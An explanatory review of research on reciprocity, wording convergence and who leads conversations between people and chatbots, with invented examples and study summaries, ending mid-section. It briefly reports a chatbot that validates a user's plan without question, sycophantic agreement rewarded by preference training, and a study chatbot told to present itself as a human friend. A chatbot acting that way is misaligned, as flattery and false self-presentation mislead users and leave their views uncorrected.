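# Reciprocity and user dependence in long conversations between people and chatbots

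## What separates a reciprocal conversation from a reactive one?

A conversation is reciprocal when what each party says depends partly on what the other has said and partly on what the speaker wants, knows or cares about. Researchers developed this idea for talk between people, but it is now relevant to chatbots too, because some people talk to one for weeks or months. Some of them use companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends, partners or characters, while others confide in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. How much each side contributes may affect whether the person comes to depend on the chatbot, meaning that they feel they need it and are distressed when it is unavailable.

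Two invented conversations show the difference. In one, a man tells a friend that he may leave the choir he has sung in for nine years. She asks whether he is tired of the singing or of the new conductor, and he admits it's the conductor. She says she left her own choir two winters ago and missed the Thursday evenings more than the music. He asks what she did with her Thursdays. She says she did very little, which reminds her to ask whether he would look at a flat with her on Saturday.

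In the other conversation, he makes the same announcement, and the chatbot replies that the choir must have become a burden. He says rehearsals run late. The chatbot answers that late rehearsals are exhausting and that anyone would want those evenings back. He says he supposes he could stop at Easter, and the chatbot says Easter sounds like a natural moment to stop.

The replies about burdens and Easter are kind and fit what he has just said, but all of their content comes from him. If he had opened by saying he wanted to sing more, the same partner would presumably have supported that too. The friend with the flat also responds to him, but she adds an experience that counts against his plan and an unrelated request, which give him something to respond to.

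A *reciprocal exchange* is a conversation in which both parties respond to each other and also bring aims, topics or information of their own. In a *reactive exchange*, at least one party only answers the other's last turn and brings nothing of its own. Either party can be the one that only answers. If the chatbot had proposed leaving at Easter, drafted the resignation letter and picked out a pottery class while the man typed "ok", the exchange would have been just as reactive. A conversation between two people can also be reactive, for example when one of them is watching football.

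Exchanges in which one speaker gives information on request are hard to classify. Someone who asks for train times and gets them has learned something, but the asker chose the subject, so the exchange is on the reactive side unless the answer adds something the asker didn't request. Most real conversations fall between fully reciprocal and fully reactive. Researchers place them by counting how often each speaker opens topics and makes requests, and separately by measuring how much each speaker reuses the other's wording.

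### Two older schemes

In 1967, the social psychologists Jones and Gerard sorted two-person interactions by what drives each person's next move: the person's own plan, the other's behaviour, or both. *Causal Preferences as a Factor in the Choice and Diagnosis of Social Contingencies* (Patch, 1988) summarises the four resulting patterns. The last two columns below add examples and a translation into the terms just defined.

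| Jones and Gerard's pattern | What drives the turns | Illustration | Reciprocal or reactive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo | Each person's own plan | Two people reading out prepared statements | Neither, since nobody responds |
| Asymmetrical | One person's own plan; the other person only responds | A salesman with a rehearsed pitch and a compliant customer | Reactive |
| Reactive | Each person only responds to the other | Strangers trading courtesies in a lift | Reactive |
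| Mutual | Both people's plans and both people's responses | Two friends with different ideas planning a holiday | Reciprocal |

Jones and Gerard call a conversation "reactive" only when both people just respond and neither directs it. The definition above also covers the asymmetrical pattern, in which one side directs the conversation and the other only responds. That pattern is more likely with a chatbot, because somebody has to supply a topic.

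People do not always notice whether a conversation is reciprocal or reactive. Patch had thirty students take turns disclosing personal facts to someone behind a partition. The partner was an accomplice trained to match the intimacy of whatever the student had just revealed, so the student controlled how personal the conversation became. Afterwards, Patch asked the students who had been in control. Those who had said they enjoyed letting a social situation control their behaviour usually recognised that they had been, but the others did not. The study was small and correlational, and a second wording of the preference question had no predictive value, but the set-up resembles a conversation with a chatbot that follows the user's lead.

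In 1988, the communication scholar Rafaeli proposed a scheme that classifies communication by how far back a reply reaches. Jensen's *'Interactivity'*, a 1998 survey of the concept, sets out the scheme's three levels. Communication is *two-way* when messages merely travel in both directions, *reactive* when a later message responds to the one before it, and *fully interactive* when a later message responds to a whole sequence of earlier ones. The formal definition, which InterPARES's glossary entry for *interactivity* reproduces, is the extent to which a third or later message bears on how earlier messages referred to still earlier ones. "You blamed the late hours last week, and today it's the conductor" would qualify as interactive, while "Conductors can be difficult" would not.

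In *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human-Computer Interaction*, Sundar, Bellur and colleagues applied this idea to machines: a system's output should depend on the user's earlier inputs as well as the latest one. They tested five versions of a film-search website on 110 people. Three versions displayed a little, some or much of the visitor's own search history, and two added a live chat, which the site attributed either to a person or to a machine. Displaying the history could strengthen people's sense that the site was responding to them in particular. Participants rated the chat as more interactive, but it did not appreciably increase that sense or their engagement. The technology is old now, but the result suggests that a visible record of what someone said earlier can produce some of the effect one might credit to conversation itself.

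Rafaeli's scale and Jones and Gerard's patterns can classify the same chatbot conversation differently. A reply that draws on twenty earlier messages to answer the twenty-first is at the top of Rafaeli's scale, even if it adds no aim, topic or information beyond what the user supplied.

### Why reciprocity matters between people

Social penetration theory, which Altman and Taylor published in 1973, is the best-known account of how conversation builds a relationship. In this theory, people grow closer through self-disclosure, which means telling each other personal things. Disclosure varies in breadth (how many topics) and depth (how private). *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) divides depth into four steps, from public facts through preferences and personal meaning to emotional vulnerability. A person might mention his job, then what he likes about it, then an ambition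 he is unsure of, then the tightness in his chest before he sends work to his boss.

Answering disclosure with disclosure is a large part of what makes a conversation reciprocal, according to the research that Kwok and colleagues review. People tend to match the level of intimacy they receive, and disclosure and liking reinforce each other. In a 1997 experiment by Aron and colleagues, participants who answered a series of increasingly personal questions could become close, but small talk does not have the same effect. The outcome also depends on whether partners reciprocate from turn to turn.

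Reis and Shaver's intimacy process model focuses instead on how people judge the responses to what they disclose. Intimacy grows the more they feel that a response shows understanding, validation and care. The model suggests that a partner who follows the other person's lead can still be satisfying. The replies about late rehearsals would score rather well, because they convey understanding.

A survey by Masterson, Ye and colleagues (2026), *The Imitation of Intimacy*, partly supports this. It covered 150 people in relationships they described as intimate, fifty each with a partner nearby, a partner at a distance and a chatbot. Chatbot users reported somewhat less intimacy, averaging 5.70 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.16 for long-distance couples and 6.18 for couples living near each other. Intimacy strongly predicted satisfaction, and at equal levels of intimacy, the kind of partner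 made no detectable difference to satisfaction. All the chatbot users had chosen such a relationship and stayed in it, so the survey cannot show how the average person would respond to one. The results do suggest that feeling understood can create considerable intimacy even when the partner has nothing to disclose.

Reactive conversations make it harder to give support or hear another person's point of view. People benefit from supporting others, but a partner that needs nothing offers no real occasion for it. In interviews for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of how young American adults cope with emotions, one participant described checking his side of a dispute with ChatGPT before confronting the other person. The chatbot agreed, and he felt more confident. He missed the chance to explain himself to someone whose view didn't start from his own account, and perhaps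 to change his mind. This is one man's description of his own habits, but the same limit applies to any conversation in which everything comes from one person, because nothing in it can correct that person.

### Neither a friend nor a television presenter

One-sided bonds are older than chatbots. In 1956 Horton and Wohl described how television presenters used close-ups, direct address and small talk to make viewers feel personally acquainted with them. They called this *para-social interaction*. Jensen quotes their description of it as "one-sided, nondialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". In *Parasocial relationships, 'stans', and 'try guys'*, Reagle quotes their statement that reciprocity between presenter and viewer "can only be suggested".

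Researchers disagree about whether a person's bond with a chatbot is one-sided. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, classes it as a modern parasocial relationship, a one-sided connection that feels intimate to the user. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) stresses that a chatbot, unlike a film star on a screen, can talk back. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play with Character.AI characters, takes a middle position, that adaptive replies can create an "illusion of reciprocity" that may be more potent than the one-way bond with a celebrity.

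Part of the disagreement is over which feature of the 1956 description should decide it. "One-sided" still seems right, because the chatbot has no life of its own for the user to share. "Controlled by the performer" seems wrong, because the user usually leads a conversation with a chatbot, whereas a television presenter leads the viewer. Both relationships are asymmetrical in Jones and Gerard's terms, but in opposite directions, so findings about television fans may not apply to chatbot users.

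Reciprocity can refer to what the system does or to what the user experiences. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a classifier had judged relevant to teenagers. They break *perceived* reciprocity into three components: replies that fit what the user just said, continuity from one conversation to the next, and the impression that the chatbot has a personality and feelings. A system can have one without the others, for instance if its replies fit but it remembers nothing from earlier conversations. Some posters felt guilty when a companion seemed hurt by their absence, although they knew it was artificial, which shows that a person can feel the obligations of a reciprocal relationship towards a partner that has no needs. The posts cannot show how common this is,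 and nobody verified the posters' ages.

### How a chatbot arrives at its reply

A modern chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a given text plausibly. It usually produces text only in response to a user's message, and does not think about the user's life between messages.

Designers choose whether a chatbot only responds to the user, and some have built chatbots that take the initiative. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a chatbot named Day that introduces its own topics, following a conversational strategy that a second model writes. The system in *Proactive AI* (2026) can return to an unresolved subject. After both sides have said goodbye, a timing component gives it another opportunity to speak, so it may start a new exchange without a message from the user.

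The model bases each reply on the *context*, which is the operator's instructions and the conversation so far, up to some maximum length. To measure how much the earlier conversation affects replies, Kwok and colleagues had a language model play users who sent the same kind of message after a run of intimate disclosures, a gradual build-up or a retreat to small talk. They scored the replies of four chatbot models on 26 kinds of behaviour. What came before the message made a statistically significant difference in 119 of 832 comparisons, about one in seven, most often in whether the model accepted the user's account of things or challenged it.

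Sustained deep disclosure seemed to matter more than any single confession. In a separate test, 38 differences appeared after a vulnerable stretch, and 30 were still detectable after four shallow turns, at a little over half their original size. One simulated user mentioned panic attacks and then moved on to schedules. When the user later needed to find the marking criteria for a project, the model added advice on what to do if searching for them brought on another attack. The users and judges in this experiment were all language models, so we don't know whether a real person would find that attentive or tiresome.

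*Memory* extends the context across conversations. The operator's software stores notes or passages from earlier sessions and gives some of them to the model when a new session begins. Over time, each user ends up with a different chatbot. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, point out that a user's five-hundredth interaction is with a meaningfully different chatbot from the tenth, partly because of the user's own past behaviour. They call the relation genuinely bidirectional. It is, in the sense that each side's output shapes the other's, but the chatbot's memories consist largely of what the user put in. If it asks about the choir in March because the man mentioned it in January, it has raised the topic itself but is using material he supplied.

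The remaining influence on the reply is training. After a model has learned to continue text, people compare alternative replies to the same message, and developers adjust the model to make the kind people prefer more likely. Often a second model, trained to predict those preferences, does most of the scoring. The human raters typically see one reply or a short exchange. In so few turns, warm agreement with a plan to leave the choir is easy to approve of, while a question about the conductor may look like an evasion. The raters don't see whether the question would have helped by Easter.

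## Who adapts their wording to whom?

When two people talk for a while, each picks up some of the other's accent, pace and phrasing, usually without noticing. In communication accommodation theory, which Howard Giles developed from his work on accents in the 1970s, speakers *converge* when they talk more like their partner, *diverge* when they talk less like them, and otherwise carry on as before. They may converge to be liked or understood, and diverge to keep their distance.

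The chatbot in the choir conversation converged when it repeated the man's words about late rehearsals and Easter. Researchers can count such repetitions across thousands of conversations, which is much easier than judging who contributed an idea. It is less certain whether the counts also show that a conversation is reactive.

Shared nouns are weak evidence of convergence, since any two people discussing a choir will both say "choir". Researchers therefore mostly count *function words*, such as articles, prepositions, pronouns and negations, which appear whatever the topic. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011) used nine families of them, 451 words in all, in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*. People adjust their use of these words to their partner's, though hardly anyone could say how many prepositions were in their own last sentence. *Chameleons* describes an older experiment in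 which researchers telephoned shopkeepers and asked "At what time does your shop close?" The shopkeepers were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than "Five o'clock".

### The convergence score

In this research, *convergence* means using a kind of word more often than usual right after the other speaker has used it. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee measure it with a subtraction. For a speaker B who replies to a speaker A:

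> convergence of B to A = P(B's reply has the feature, given that A's message had it) − P(B's reply has the feature)

Suppose a woman replies to a friend 100 times, and the feature is a negation such as "not" or "never". Thirty of her 100 replies contain one, so her usual rate is 0.30. Forty of the friend's messages contain a negation, and so do 22 of her replies to those messages, which is a rate of 0.55. Her convergence to him is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25. A score of zero would mean his negations made no difference to hers, and a negative score would mean she used fewer than usual after his.

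Measuring his convergence to her takes a separate count of his replies to her messages, and the result might be only 0.02. The formula can therefore show that one person adapts more than the other. It also doesn't penalise her for using a negation when he used none. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee preferred it to an ordinary correlation because a message like "What?" is too short to contain most features, and a reply that contains them shouldn't count as failing to match it.

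One drawback of the score is that it depends on how often A uses the feature. In the example, 8 of her 60 replies to messages without a negation contained one, about 13%, so a negation from him raised her chance of using one from 13% to 55%. If he had used negations in 90 of his 100 messages and she had reacted in exactly the same way, her usual rate would have risen to about 0.51 and her score would have fallen to 0.04. This matters for chatbots because they write long messages, and a long message contains most kinds of function word.

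### ChatGPT and its users

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, applied the formula to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. The sample includes up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. Each conversation has two to ten pairs of turns. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. For comparison, Blevins scored two collections of English conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support for the Ubuntu operating system. The table gives the English results, with function-word scores averaged over the nine families.

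| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to users | .068 | .442 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | .035 | .141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 |
| People asking for Ubuntu support | .022 | .104 |
| People giving Ubuntu support | .020 | .103 |

On average, ChatGPT was 6.8 percentage points more likely than usual to use a given kind of function word if the user had just used it, and users were 3.5 points more likely to do so after ChatGPT had. Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, while ChatGPT adapted to them far more. The comparison with conversations between people is available only for English, but ChatGPT adapted more than its users did in all eight languages. Its function-word scores were roughly two to three times theirs, and its noun scores three to four times.

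Users did depart from the human pattern on negations, with a convergence score of .081, whereas people in the other two collections barely converged on them. ChatGPT scored .213, and Blevins suggests that its heavy echoing of "no" and "not" may have led users to do more of the same.

The direction of the difference seems reliable, but its size is hard to interpret. ChatGPT's replies are so long that they contain most function words whatever the user wrote, which leaves little room for it to exceed its usual rate. By the arithmetic above, these long replies also lower the scores of the users who answer them, and it isn't clear whose scores are lowered more.

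The noun scores have a different problem, because some of the .442 is ordinary relevance. Blevins kept mainly nouns with at least one synonym, so that repeating one would reflect a choice, but the English list includes "code", "function" and "file". A programmer who asks why a function fails will get a reply containing "function", because a sensible answer needs the word. A long reply also has more room to repeat a noun than a short question does.

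Studies using other methods and models have found similar results. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth had sixteen language models fill in turns of existing conversations and compared the results with what people had originally written. The models converged strongly to the style of the conversation, so the convergence isn't peculiar to ChatGPT. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a 2026 conference abstract on 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, also reports that the AI accommodates more than the user does. The two sides converged in meaning in about 77% of cases, but their wording diverged in about 57%.

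A model can also adapt its language to another model. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave copies of GPT-4o different styles of speech and had them discuss what makes a day good. In the second half of a conversation, each copy reused sentence structures from its partner's first half more than structures from a copy in another conversation. The effect was nearly as strong as in telephone calls between people. Kandra and colleagues suggest this happens because a model's context holds the conversation word for word, which is more than a human speaker can remember.

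The finding that users treat ChatGPT like a person may hold only for the features Blevins counted. *Human Alignment* (2025) describes a cooperative game in which two players try to agree on a word. People used more self-referential language with a language model than with another person. They also adapted differently to the model, and how they adapted depended partly on what they believed their partner to be.

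### Does the mirroring build up over a conversation?

Three analyses of WildChat have results that seem to conflict on whether the two sides become more alike over time, as might be expected if each reply echoes the last message a little. Blevins found no steady trend. Across eight languages, two kinds of speaker and two kinds of word, 10 of the 32 possible trends were statistically significant, and they went in different directions. On function words, for example, both users and ChatGPT converged more over time in Russian and less in Portuguese.

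Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, found a decline. They compared 15,881 English conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 conversations between two people who had received short texts to talk about. Their score rates how similar each message is to the one before it, from 0 to 1, on four channels:

- vocabulary, the share of all the different words in the two messages that appear in both;
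- function words, the closeness of the two rates, so that rates of 40% and 60% give 1 − 20/100 = 0.8;
- politeness, the same calculation for hedges, "please", thanks, apologies and affirmations;
- emotional tone, the closeness of the two messages on a scale from negative to positive.

The overall score is the average, so a reply with scores of 0.10, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.90 would get 0.575. In both collections, similarity fell steeply during the first tenth or fifth of the conversation. It then levelled off between people but kept falling between people and ChatGPT. ChatGPT's replies became less similar to the user's messages in 56% of conversations and more similar in 44%. Users' replies became less similar to ChatGPT's messages in 52% and more similar in 48%.

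This tendency is weak, and the contrast with people is not consistent across measures. In the human pairs, the second speaker's replies lost more similarity in vocabulary and politeness than ChatGPT's did. The contrast is clearer in emotional tone, where ChatGPT's similarity to the user fell fastest, while between people tone was the most stable of the four measures.

Mitiaeva and Xiao also examined which features of a message predicted a more similar reply. Softening expressions, such as hedges, apologies and indirect requests, predicted more similarity when a person used them (a coefficient of +0.303) and less when ChatGPT did (−0.470). None of the other three groups of politeness features changed direction. Messages that gave the other party some say, such as "Should I call someone for you?", predicted more similarity in both settings, and heavily organised language predicted less. Moral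 language about purity showed the opposite pattern to softening expressions, predicting less similarity between people and more when ChatGPT used it.

Mitiaeva and Xiao interpret the reversals as a sign that devices which help people cooperate can hinder cooperation when a chatbot uses them. The reversal for softening may have a more mundane explanation. Softeners include hedges, thanks and apologies, which the politeness channel also compares. If ChatGPT apologises and the user just types the next request, that channel scores close to zero, whereas two messages with no courtesies score one. The negative coefficient may therefore mainly reflect users not returning ChatGPT's courtesies, which would still be a small failure of reciprocity on the user's side.

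A third analysis found that only users gradually converged toward their partner's wording. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, studied 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, each with at least five pairs of turns. They compared the function words in every message with those in the partner's previous message and with those in a message from an unrelated conversation. They then subtracted the second similarity from the first to isolate the similarity specific to that conversation.

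Over ten turns, this extra similarity averaged .068 for GPT-4o and .037 for users. (The figures look like Blevins's, but the units differ.) GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply, where its extra similarity was .171, and then settled at a lower level. Users started lower and gained about .004 per turn. Their gain came entirely from forms of "I" and "you," and it appeared in open-ended conversations but not in those about coding.

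The users' gain in similarity to the chatbot held in ten repetitions with different random comparisons, but it is small. Similarity rose in only 50.2% of individual conversations. The gain also may not be adaptation. Chen and colleagues found that people say "I" less as a conversation goes on, and that strangers talking on the telephone do the same. GPT-4o rarely uses "I" from the start, so a user who would have said "I" less by the tenth turn anyway will become more similar to it without adapting to it.

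The three results can all be true, because the studies measured different things. Blevins measured how strongly each message affects the next one. If that effect is constant, the trend is flat, but Blevins points out that two speakers could still grow more alike as their small adjustments add up. Mitiaeva and Xiao measured how similar neighbouring messages are, whatever the reason. If a user opens with a careful paragraph and later types "shorter please", the overlap in vocabulary drops sharply, even if neither side has changed its habits. Chen and colleagues removed the similarity that any user's messages would have to any GPT-4o message, which makes a slow change on the user's side easier to detect.

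Part of the disagreement also disappears when the chatbot's first reply is included. Chen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because users have no equivalent turn. When they included it, GPT-4o's extra similarity also declined over the conversation. The steep early drop that Mitiaeva and Xiao report may partly be the same effect, in which the first reply matches the opening message very closely and later replies match less closely.

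### Is a chatbot that mirrors its user only following?

The best reason to think so comes from research on power. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, measured convergence in about 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,000 between lawyers and judges at the US Supreme Court. People with less power converged more than people with more power, and people in general converged more towards the powerful. Speakers also converged more when they needed to persuade someone who held the opposite view. By this standard, ChatGPT talks to its user as a less powerful speaker talks to a more powerful one.

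But a chatbot has no case to win, and wording can converge even when the writer has nothing to gain. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee found that characters in the scripts of 617 films converged on all nine families of function words, though less than people did on Twitter. A scriptwriter writes both sides of the dialogue and gains no approval from either character, so the writers had presumably absorbed an idea of how conversation sounds. A language model trained on human writing could pick up the same pattern without being subordinate to anyone.

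Mirroring can also occur in a fully reciprocal exchange. Between people it often accompanies rapport, and Chen and colleagues review studies that link matching function words to the start of relationships and to cohesion in groups. Two friends planning a holiday may echo each other constantly while arguing for different countries. Someone half-listening to a story may say "Right" every time without echoing the speaker or adding anything. In the choir conversation, the chatbot could have reused the man's words and still given him something to answer by replying, "Rehearsals ran late under the old conductor too, and you never thought of stopping."

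A convergence score can't distinguish that reply from the one about exhausting late rehearsals. It also doesn't measure opinion, so a chatbot could be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering the user more than the facts warrant, without adopting any of the user's wording.

Some evidence suggests that the copying isn't mutual adjustment, though it looks similar. When people talk repeatedly about the same things, they settle on conventions, which are shared ways of referring to those things that both sides keep using. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of people form conventions, as do pairs of language models, but mixed pairs do not. A chatbot can repeat a user's word in the next message without the two having settled on it as a convention.

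The conversations behind these results also differ from those in which dependence might develop. They are with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and related models, which are old by late 2026. Mitiaeva and Xiao found that similarity held up better with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, so mirroring may vary considerably between models. Most of the exchanges also look practical. Using a keyword search, Chen and colleagues classed 465 of their 1,319 conversations as coding and only 22 as advice. All three analyses treat each conversation separately, so none follows the same person from week to week.

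Mirroring might make a reactive exchange *feel* reciprocal, even if it is poor evidence that the exchange is reactive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Psychology of Human Connection* (Boyd and Markowitz, 2026) includes this idea in a general theory of how people come to relate to AI. One of the theory's four principles is "linguistic reciprocity". Boyd and Markowitz argue that a chatbot's adaptive language can "simulate mutual understanding" and draw out emotional investment, and they offer the theory as a framework for research to test.

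Two sets of experiments suggest different answers. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* reports three experiments by Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, each with 100 people who knew they were talking to a machine. In the third, the chatbot imitated either the participant's personality or its opposite. Participants felt much more affiliation with the chatbot that resembled them, and according to the researchers' summary, *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, they also wrote to it in more positive language.

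*The Adaptation Paradox* reports the opposite result for style. In this experiment, 162 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, the chatbot had a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the other half, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages before each reply and gave the chatbot a new style instruction, such as to be casual and sociable. People rated the style-matching chatbot as less personal, less humanlike and less satisfying. They even rated it as less adaptive, at 3.74 on a five-point scale against 4.14 for the fixed style.

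The researchers' explanation is that when a chatbot's style changes from turn to turn, it stops seeming to belong to anyone. This came from exploratory analysis and they didn't test it directly, but it could reconcile the two results, because Castiello and colleagues' chatbot had a consistent personality that matched the user's.

The experiment is also a weaker test of mirroring than it first appears, because the two versions matched their users' function words about equally when averaged over the conversation. The extra software only prevented a slow decline in matching that occurred with the fixed style. Participants who preferred the fixed style were therefore choosing a chatbot that mirrored them about as much overall while keeping a recognisable voice.

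## Who leads the conversation, and who gives anything back?

To find out who is leading a conversation, a researcher has to look at what each turn does, because convergence is a poor guide. This means noting who opens topics and who drops them, who asks questions and whether they follow up on the answers, who returns to something said much earlier, and who objects, reveals something personal or offers support. The researcher can also count each speaker's turns and words.

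Leading a conversation is different from contributing to it. An interviewer can choose every subject and reveal nothing, while the guest supplies nearly all the content. Reciprocity requires both sides to contribute, but the best-established methods measure who leads, perhaps because questions are easier to recognise than contributions.

### Scoring how far each turn steers

In 1988 the linguists Linell, Gustavsson and Juvonen proposed *initiative-response analysis*, which scores each turn by how much it steers what comes next and how much the previous turn steered it. They distinguished three ways to dominate a conversation: talking more, introducing more topics, and directing what the other person does while avoiding being directed. The scores are meant to measure the third.

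The full scheme sorts turns into eighteen categories on a six-point scale. Borysov and Vasylieva (2022), in *Communicative Analysis of Dialogical Interaction*, apply it to two telephone calls from novels, where the main scores work like this:

- 6 for a question or request that doesn't respond to anything
- 5 for a statement that doesn't respond to anything
- 4 for a response that also asks for something
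- 3 for a response that adds something without asking
- 2 for a bare response
- 1 for silence when a response was due

A speaker's index is their typical score, and the difference between the two indices shows who dominates. (Borysov and Vasylieva define the index as a median, but their worked examples use the mean.) Four accompanying percentages show how often a speaker expands on a response, asks for something, jumps to an unrelated topic, or sidesteps the main point of what the other person just said.

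In one of the calls, from Michael Connelly's *Angels Flight*, an inspector phones a detective to accuse him of leaking to the press. She uses 107 words to his 18 and introduces 13 topics to his 4, but his index is slightly higher than hers (4.75 against 4.6) because most of his turns are questions and she answers them. The call has only nine turns, and recoding one of his would reverse the result, but it illustrates how one person can lead a conversation while the other does most of the talking.

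Word counts can also mislead when one person finds speaking difficult. In *The paradox of helping*, people with aphasia (a language impairment caused by brain damage) averaged 156 words, while their conversation partners averaged 412. The researchers did not want to mistake the effects of aphasia for domination by the partner, so they used Linell's scheme.

### Who has control of a turn?

Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, used a simpler method, which Whittaker had developed with Stenton two years earlier. It sorts utterances into four kinds and assigns control of the conversation by rule:

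- A statement gives control to the speaker, unless it answers a question, in which case the person who asked keeps control.
- A command gives control to the speaker.
- A question gives control to the speaker, unless it responds to a question or command.
- A prompt, such as "okay" or "uh-huh", leaves control with the listener.

Control of a conversation can pass from one person to the other in three ways. The person who has it may give it up with a prompt, or signal that they have finished by repeating or summarising what they said. Otherwise the other person takes it uninvited, which Walker and Whittaker call an interruption even if the two don't talk over each other.

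They applied the rules to 1,862 turns of conversation between people. When an expert talked a novice through assembling a water pump, the expert had control for 91% of turns. Control was much more even when callers asked for advice, with the expert having it for 60% of turns on a radio show about money and 51% on a software support line. The pump expert knew everything needed to finish the job, while the advisers depended on callers to describe their problems. The novices mostly took control when something went wrong with the pump.

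A conversation with a chatbot about one's own life is more like the advice calls, because the user has the facts. So an even split of control would be unsurprising and wouldn't show that the chatbot had contributed much.

It is also unclear whether having control benefits a person. In *The Role of Initiative in Tutorial Dialogue*, Core, Moore and Zinn coded initiative in typed lessons in basic electronics that one human tutor gave to 23 students. Two annotators applied the coding rules consistently, with an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The researchers expected students who took more initiative to learn more, but found no relation (a correlation of −0.07). The student's share of the words did correlate with learning, at 0.6, though students who were following the lesson may have had more to write.

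The students' share of the words and their share of control moved in opposite directions. When the tutor taught by asking questions, students wrote 33% of the words but had control for 10% of turns. When she taught by explaining, they wrote 26% of the words and had control for 21% of turns. Under the rules, questions give the tutor control even when they are meant to get the student to do the thinking.

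### Ten turns coded by hand

The following exchange between a woman and a chatbot is invented. The table applies Walker and Whittaker's rules and the six-point scale to it, and marks a turn as containing an initiative if it opens a topic, asks for something or changes direction.

| Turn | What happens | Kind of turn | Who has control | Score | Initiative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The woman says she may give up her allotment | Statement | Woman | 5 | Yes |
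| 2 | The chatbot says that must be a hard decision and asks what has changed | Question | Chatbot | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | She says her knees hurt after an hour of digging | Answer | Chatbot | 2 | No |
| 4 | It says digging is hard on the knees and asks how long she has had the plot | Question | Chatbot | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | She says eleven years, and adds that her neighbour has offered to take half | Answer | Chatbot | 3 | Yes |
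| 6 | It says sharing sounds like a sensible compromise | Statement | Chatbot | 3 | No |
| 7 | She asks whether half a plot is enough for beans | Question | Woman | 4 | Yes |
| 8 | It says half a plot is plenty | Answer | Woman | 2 | No |
| 9 | She says "Good" | Prompt | Chatbot | 2 | No |
| 10 | It asks what other hobbies she has | Question | Chatbot | 6 | Yes |

Each party makes three of the six initiatives, or 50%. This depends on judging that turn 5 counts as one, because the woman answers a question and then mentions her neighbour's offer without being asked. If it doesn't count, her share falls to two out of five, or 40%. If only requests and questions count, she has one out of four, or 25%.

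The chatbot is further ahead on the other measures. It has control for seven of the ten turns. Its scores average 3.8 over five turns, while hers average 3.2 over five.

Yet the woman supplies almost everything in the conversation, including the allotment, the knees, the neighbour and the beans. The chatbot contributes an opinion about sharing, one fact that she asked for, and a question about hobbies that it could ask anyone. Nouri and Traum (2014), in *Initiative Taking in Negotiation*, use separate labels for adding something unrequested and for obliging the other person to respond. Most of the chatbot's initiatives oblige the woman to respond but add nothing. When she mentions the neighbour, she offers something new that the chatbot is free to ignore.

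If the chatbot had instead pointed out in turn 6 that many allotment associations forbid sharing a plot, she would have learned something that might change her plan. The exchange would have been more reciprocal, but every number above would have stayed the same.

### Fewer turns with a machine

In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) compared how 78 university students of German in Belgium and the United States shared a conversation with a person and with an AI. Each student played a spot-the-difference game in German twice, once with a classmate and once with an OpenAI voice model. The players had to find the differences between two pictures of a haunted house by describing them. The AI worked from a written description because it made too many mistakes with the pictures.

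| Average for each learner | With a classmate | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turns taken by the learner | 66.5 | 22.2 |
| Words per turn | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| Share of the time spent speaking | 48% | 37% |
| Delay before answering | 0.32 seconds | 0.61 seconds |

Learners took fewer but longer turns with the AI than with a classmate. Multiplying turns by words per turn suggests that they said about 400 words to the AI and 800 to a classmate. This estimate is rough because the word figures exclude conversations in which the learner took fewer than eight turns, and 15 of the 78 AI conversations were that short. The AI took up more of the time than a classmate did, although it was told to keep to one or two sentences.

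Scheinberg and colleagues describe the AI conversations as "supported monologue". These had a third as many turns as the conversations between classmates, which left fewer opportunities for either side to react to the other. But the study didn't count questions, topics or initiatives, so it can't show which side led. Many of the 66 turns between classmates could have been just "ja" or "okay", and an 18-word turn could be either a dutiful answer or something the learner volunteered. The game also required both players to contribute, because each had information the other needed, while a conversation about someone's choir has no such requirement.

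The 48% is less informative than it looks, too. Both classmates in a pair count towards the average, so it would be close to half even if one of them did most of the talking. (The spread of the results suggests that few pairs were that lopsided.)

The learners did not seem to mind speaking for less of the time. Among the 55 who completed both surveys, share of speaking time didn't predict satisfaction with the AI, but those who paused less while speaking were more satisfied. Practising a language for ten minutes is very different from confiding in a chatbot for months, but the result is a reason not to assume that people notice or dislike an uneven split.

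### A chatbot that brings up its own topics

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, 22 adults talked for about a month with Day, a chatbot that raises topics itself. Participants averaged nine sessions and 168 messages each. They knew that Day was an AI, but it had instructions to present itself as a human friend and to be curious about their lives.

Day opened the conversation, and participants could leave at any time. Before each session, the model that planned Day's strategy read the whole chat history and wrote a profile of the participant and a list of goals. One goal was to understand the roots of a participant's guilt.

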